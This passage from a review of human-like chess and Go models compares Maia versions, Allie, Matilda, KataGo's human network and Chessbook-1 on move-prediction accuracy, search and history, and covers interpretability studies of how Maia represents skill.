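Published descriptions of Maia disagree about whether it uses the moves before the current position. In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues wrote that it relies solely on the current game state, and they presented Allie's use of history as an advantage. In the published paper, they wrote only that Maia lacks "full move history information", which is compatible with the 2020 paper, in which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg reported that adding the previous 12 ply raised accuracy by about 3 points. Anderson's own group has also been inconsistent. Tang and colleagues wrote that Maia-2 needs only the current board, whereas earlier models needed six, but *Chessformer* lists Maia* as using no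 history.

The input format clears up some of this. Siu and Istead list Maia's input as the 112 planes, or 8-by-8 grids, that Leela uses, which in Leela's standard format hold the current position and the seven before it. That format has room for seven ply of history rather than 12, so the exact length remains unclear, but Maia was evidently built to use some history. Leela's software can also fill in the earlier positions when it is given only the current one. The same Maia network can therefore run with or without the real earlier moves, so a description of how someone ran it may not match how it was trained.

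Zhang and colleagues do not specify in either version of their paper whether they ran Maia* with history, and the instructions in their code repository, ippolito-cmu's *Allie the Chess Bot*, give evaluation commands only for Allie. Maia*'s accuracy of 51.6% was about the same as that of the Maia networks in 2020, which would be surprising if it had lost 3 points from running without history. This is only weak evidence that it had history, because the two test sets differ.

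History might also matter less than the 2020 figure suggests. The developer of *Zugwise move prior*, a small chess model, compared Maia's top move with and without history in 42 positions and found no differences. The sample is too small to settle much, because even if history changed the top move in 3% of positions, a sample of 42 would show no change more than a quarter of the time.

If Maia* did run without history and lost the full 3 points, a fairer score would be about 54.6%. Allie would still be ahead, but by about 1 point instead of 4.

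## How much search human-like play needs: Maia-3, Matilda and Go

For Maia-3, released in May 2026, Anderson's group adopted Allie's test set and its way of encoding ratings, but not its search. Maia-3 still predicted human moves more accurately than Allie did with search. In July, *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) added Stockfish's scores to a Maia-3 network and improved on Maia-3's predictions, mainly for players rated above 2800.

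### From nine networks to one

The group's earlier model, Maia-2, had already replaced the nine original networks with one. Because the original networks were trained separately, their predictions could change erratically as ratings rose. One network might find the right move in a position, the next might blunder, and the one after that might find the move again, which is not how people usually improve. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 1% of positions with the original networks and 27% with Maia-2.

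Maia-2 predicted human moves slightly more accurately than the original Maia networks. Averaged over three skill groups, it matched 53.3% of moves, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia network and 52.4% if the best network were chosen for each group. On Allie's test set, Maia-2 led Maia* by only 0.4 percentage points.

Maia-2 sorts players into 11 rating groups and also takes the opponent's group into account. Maia-3 replaces the groups with Allie's blend of a weak and a strong rating token, but sets the tokens at ratings of 0 and 5000 instead of Allie's 500 and 3000. A 1500-rated player is therefore represented by 70% of the weak token and 30% of the strong one.

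### Squares as tokens

A transformer uses an operation called attention to set how much information each token takes from the others. Allie's tokens are moves, while Maia-3's are the 64 squares of the board. Each square's token encodes the piece on it now, the pieces on it in the seven previous positions, and both players' ratings.

Distance matters less on a chessboard than in a sentence, where nearby words usually matter most to each other. A bishop on a1, for example, may attack h8 but not a2. Maia-3 therefore computes an extra set of attention weights from each position, which can link squares that are a rook's or a knight's move apart. In the 5-million-parameter version, this raised accuracy by about 0.7 points over simpler ways of encoding the squares' locations. To predict a move, the network scores every pairing of a starting square with a destination.

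The largest Maia-3, with 79 million parameters, matched 57.1% of human moves without search, while Allie, with 355 million, matched 55.9% with search. Even the 5-million-parameter Maia-3 reached 55.4%. Maia-3's training data also differed from Allie's, with newer games and about equal representation of all skill levels, so its design may not account for the whole lead.

Maia-3's lead is largest among strong players, where search had most helped Allie and the Maia networks in the piKL paper. A better network can apparently provide some of the benefit that earlier models got from search. *Chessformer* suggests there is little left to gain among weaker players, because their moves are fairly simple but inconsistent, and accuracy levels off at around 50%. Strong players are more consistent, but predicting their moves takes a more capable model.

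Maia-2 used only the current position, because Tang and colleagues considered the effect of earlier moves "anecdotally small". The Maia-3 team tested this on the 5-million-parameter version, which matched 54.0% of human moves with no history and 55.4% with seven past positions. Using 31 past positions gave no further improvement. History helped most at low ratings, and the benefit shrank steadily as ratings rose.

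The same square-based design also strengthened Leela, the engine whose architecture the first Maia used. In matches of 2,000 games, Leela with a Chessformer network beat Leela with an older network of about the same size by 105 to 112 Elo points.

### Adding Stockfish's scores to Maia-3

Allie searches with a policy and a value function that both come from human games. Matilda instead gets its search from an engine that only looks for the best move, and a small network learns how much to rely on it. Matilda directly reuses Maia-3's trained weights.

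For each position, Matilda works in four steps:

1. The 23-million-parameter Maia-3, which stays frozen throughout, gives every legal move a raw score. Matilda keeps the 16 most likely moves. These include the person's actual move 99.7% of the time, even above 3000.
2. Stockfish searches those 16 moves and reports how good each one is, how far it falls short of the best, and where it ranks.
3. A network with 1.7 million parameters compares the 16 moves and adds a correction to each raw score.
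4. Matilda converts the raw scores of all legal moves into probabilities.

Adding 1 to a move's raw score multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7. If Maia-3 gave two moves 60% and 40%, a correction of 1 to the less likely move would change the split to about 36% and 64%. All corrections start at zero, so Matilda's predictions are identical to Maia-3's before training.

Carlson measured the result mainly by negative log-likelihood (NLL). For a single move, the NLL is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the move the person played. It is 0 for a probability of 100%, 0.69 for 50%, and 2.30 for 10%, so a lower average is better. Unlike move-matching accuracy, NLL gives a model credit for ranking the person's move a close second.

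| Player's rating | Reduction in NLL against Maia-3 | Blitz games only | Part due to engine scores in a paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 0.46% | – | – |
| 2600–2700 | 0.58% | – | – |
| 2700–2800 | 0.56% | 0.38% | – |
| 2800–2900 | 4.3% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.9% | 11.6% | 5.1% |
| Above 3000 | 21.9% | 18.5% | 9.6% |

Above 3000, the average NLL fell from 1.165 to 0.910, which means the typical probability the model gave to the person's move rose from 31% to 40%. Move-matching accuracy rose from 61.1% to 68.2%. The blitz figures are a fairer comparison because Maia-3 never trained on the slower rapid games.

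The jump at 2800 partly reflects how Carlson prepared the data. Stockfish scored every position from players rated 2800 or higher, but between 2500 and 2800 it scored only the rapid games. About 97% of the positions between 2700 and 2800 came from blitz, so Matilda usually had no engine scores to use there. The gain was 6.8% in the few rapid games in that band, though Maia-3's unfamiliarity with rapid chess probably explains some of it. Below 2500, Matilda had no engine scores and performed almost exactly like Maia-3. The table therefore cannot show the level at which search begins to help.

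The paired test is better evidence that the engine scores themselves matter. Carlson trained two copies of the small network on the same games from players rated 2800 and above, and gave Stockfish's scores to only one. The copy without them improved on Maia-3 by about 0.5%, so extra training on elite games did little by itself. The scores reduced NLL by a further 2.3% to 9.6%, with larger reductions at higher ratings. Leela's scores gave similar gains for players rated up to 3000, but a smaller gain of 6.6% above that. Both copies trained on less data than the final Matilda, so the test does not show how much of the final 21.9% comes from search.

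Bots could easily have produced a false result, since many of them play an engine's moves. Accounts that Lichess had labelled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules supplied 76 to 98% of the raw data above a rating of 3000. Carlson removed them from both training and testing. That left 105 players in the top band of the test, and predictions improved for 91% of them. Some players who secretly use engines may remain, because the filter removes only accounts that Lichess had caught.

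### Human calculation or resemblance to an engine?

Carlson attributes Matilda's gains to human calculation. In this account, Maia-3 captures the moves strong players recognize at a glance, and Stockfish stands in for the checking they do afterwards. The main evidence is a breakdown of the paired test by what the player did and whether Maia-3's top move was a mistake.

| Maia-3's favourite move | Player chose Stockfish's top move | Player chose another move |
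|---|---|---|
| Sound | +21.4% (23,317 positions) | −4.2% (23,456) |
| At least a pawn worse than the best | +41.3% (886) | −3.8% (1,673) |

*Positive figures mean that engine scores improved the prediction.*

The gain was largest when Maia-3's top prediction was a mistake and the player chose Stockfish's move instead. Carlson interprets this as an expert checking a tempting move and rejecting it. But a network that had only learned to move probability towards Stockfish's choice would produce much the same table, because its predictions would improve when the player agreed with Stockfish and get worse otherwise. The 886 positions behind the 41% figure also contributed much less to the total improvement than the positions where Maia-3's top prediction was sound.

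When the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a mistake, players rated above 3000 avoided it 83% of the time, so they clearly see problems that Maia-3 misses. They may find these problems by calculating, or they may reject a bad move on sight because they recognize more patterns than Maia-3 does. Maia-3 probably predicts these players' moves poorly in any case, because its training put everyone above 2600 into one group and used no more data from that group than from a single 100-point band at lower ratings.

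If Stockfish stands in for human calculation, it should help less when players have no time to calculate. Matilda's lead over Maia-3 was larger, however, when the player had under 10 seconds left (4.1%) than when the player had over a minute (2.6%). But this difference may reflect Maia-3's training, which left out positions played in time trouble. An engine's search helps predict elite moves, but Carlson's results do not establish that elite players find those moves by searching.

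### Human-like Go

In July 2024, the Go program KataGo gained a network that predicts human moves. Users can set it to any rank from beginner to top amateur, or to professional play in a chosen year as far back as 1800. Its predictions reflect changes in fashion, including an early corner invasion that professionals began playing much more often in 2017 and 2018, around the time AlphaZero appeared.

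KataGo's release notes, *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, do not mention Maia, and neither does the developer's forum announcement, *KataGo v1.15.x*. Some influence would still be plausible, because the developer, David Wu, also co-wrote the piKL paper, which ran Maia's networks. But the announcement describes KataGo's human-like network as "catching up" with Go programs such as Crazy Stone and Zen, which imitated human moves before AlphaGo. KataGo offered one adjustable network with a more modern design, available inside its usual analysis. On this evidence, the network shares an idea with Maia but took nothing specific from it.

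According to the release notes, the network's raw predictions are like a top player's "first instinct with no reading" (reading is the Go term for calculation) and will be less accurate for strong players, who read well. A later update, KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis + more bugfixes*, added a setting that combines the network with search. With this setting, KataGo plays at a very strong and possibly superhuman level while keeping some human style.

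Carlson repeated the Matilda experiment in Go, using KataGo's human network in place of Maia-3 and a separate KataGo network to search the candidate moves. For professionals, search reduced NLL by 1.8% in games from 2014–15 and by 2.2% in games from 2025. The earlier games predate AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, so those professionals cannot have been repeating moves learned from modern engines. This weakens one version of the resemblance objection, but the best players and the best programs may still arrive at the same good moves independently.

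Search made no measurable difference for amateurs in Go. This fits the chess results, where search helped most with the strongest players, but the Go comparison between amateurs and professionals was uneven. Carlson's program searched every candidate move separately for the professionals but ran one shared search for the amateurs, which left about two-thirds of the candidates without scores.

### Three models on the same games

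Allie's experiments showed that a model can predict moves well and still play at the wrong strength. Marcus (2026) found the same problem when comparing three newer models in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*. Marcus made one of them, Chessbook-1, for training games on the chess site Chessbook. In an earlier post, *chess move prediction*, Marcus had called Maia-2 "the gold standard" and set out to beat it.

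The other two were Maia-3 and Allie 2.0. The original Allie's ippolito-cmu repository describes Allie 2.0 as faster and significantly better. The version in the comparison has 5.6 billion parameters, about 16 times as many as the original.

Marcus tested the models on Lichess games from September 2026, after all their training data ended. On 28,000 blitz positions without time scrambles, the three models were statistically tied: Allie 2.0 matched 57.5% of the players' moves, and Maia-3 and Chessbook-1 each matched 57.3%. On 30,000 positions from all kinds of games, Allie 2.0 led by about a percentage point at most ratings. Chessbook-1 was slightly ahead of Maia-3 on these positions, mainly in very fast games and in the last seconds on the clock, which Maia-3's training did not cover.

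Marcus also graded each model from 0 to 100 on five abilities.

| Ability | Chessbook-1 | Maia-3 | Allie 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting human moves | 96 | 85 | 99 |
| Matching playing strength | 81 | 56 | 48 |
| Playing in time scrambles | 84 | 57 | 99 |
| Predicting thinking time | 98 | none | 73 |
| Predicting who wins | 97 | 80 | 99 |

*"None" means that the model does not have this ability.*

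No model led on every measure. Allie 2.0 was best at predicting moves and results but worst at matching strength, which drifted for both weak and strong players. Maia-3 played too strongly at low ratings. Marcus, who graded the models and chose what to measure, makes a competing product. Still, Marcus gave Allie 2.0 the top grade on three of the five abilities, and the blitz results do not favour Chessbook-1.

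### How Maia represents skill

By late 2026, researchers were also studying Maia to learn how a network imitates players of different strengths. The team released Maia-3's trained networks in the public repository *Maia-3*, and Maia-2 is also public. Because each covers all ratings with one set of weights, a researcher can change the rating, keep everything else fixed, and see what changes inside the network.

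In November, *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) asked whether Maia-2 plays worse at low skill settings because it represents less information about the position or because it uses the same information differently. The team, which includes Anderson, collected more than a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at its lowest setting but finds the best move at higher ones. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict facts about the position from the network's internal state. The probes covered 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat.

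The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating setting. When Maia-2 imitates a weak player who overlooks a threatened knight, its internal state still encodes the threat.

The team then retrained only Maia-2's final layer, which turns the internal state into moves, making a separate version for each concept. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. A final layer trained only on the network's highest rating setting still reached 80.0% in the lowest band, so the internal state there also contained the information needed for the better move.

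Jiao and colleagues point out that Maia-2's rating setting acts on the earlier layers, so the results do not mean that the model normally applies it in the final layer. A layer retrained for one concept usually did worse than the original on positions about other concepts, so each may have learned something as narrow as moving a threatened piece to safety. The team examined only the network, so the results also do not show that human beginners notice threats and then ignore them.

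*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studies where in Maia-3 the rating setting has its effect. The 23-million-parameter version has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, the units that pass information between squares. Litman switched off each head in turn and recorded how much the raw score of a chosen move changed. The average layer number, weighted by these changes, shows how deep in the network the important computation is.

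Litman began with forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once. As the rating setting rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased at every step, by a total of 0.88 layers for knight forks and between 0.52 and 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. One early head contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two later heads contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at high ratings as at low ones.

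The computation behind blunders also moved to later layers, even though Maia-3 gave blunders less probability, so greater confidence in good moves does not explain the shift. Litman compares the result to evidence that human experts plan further ahead than beginners. That comparison is weak, because Maia-3 runs all eight layers at every rating, and a later layer does not have to represent a later move. The shift was also about the same for puzzles with checkmate in one, two and three moves, although the longer puzzles require looking further ahead.
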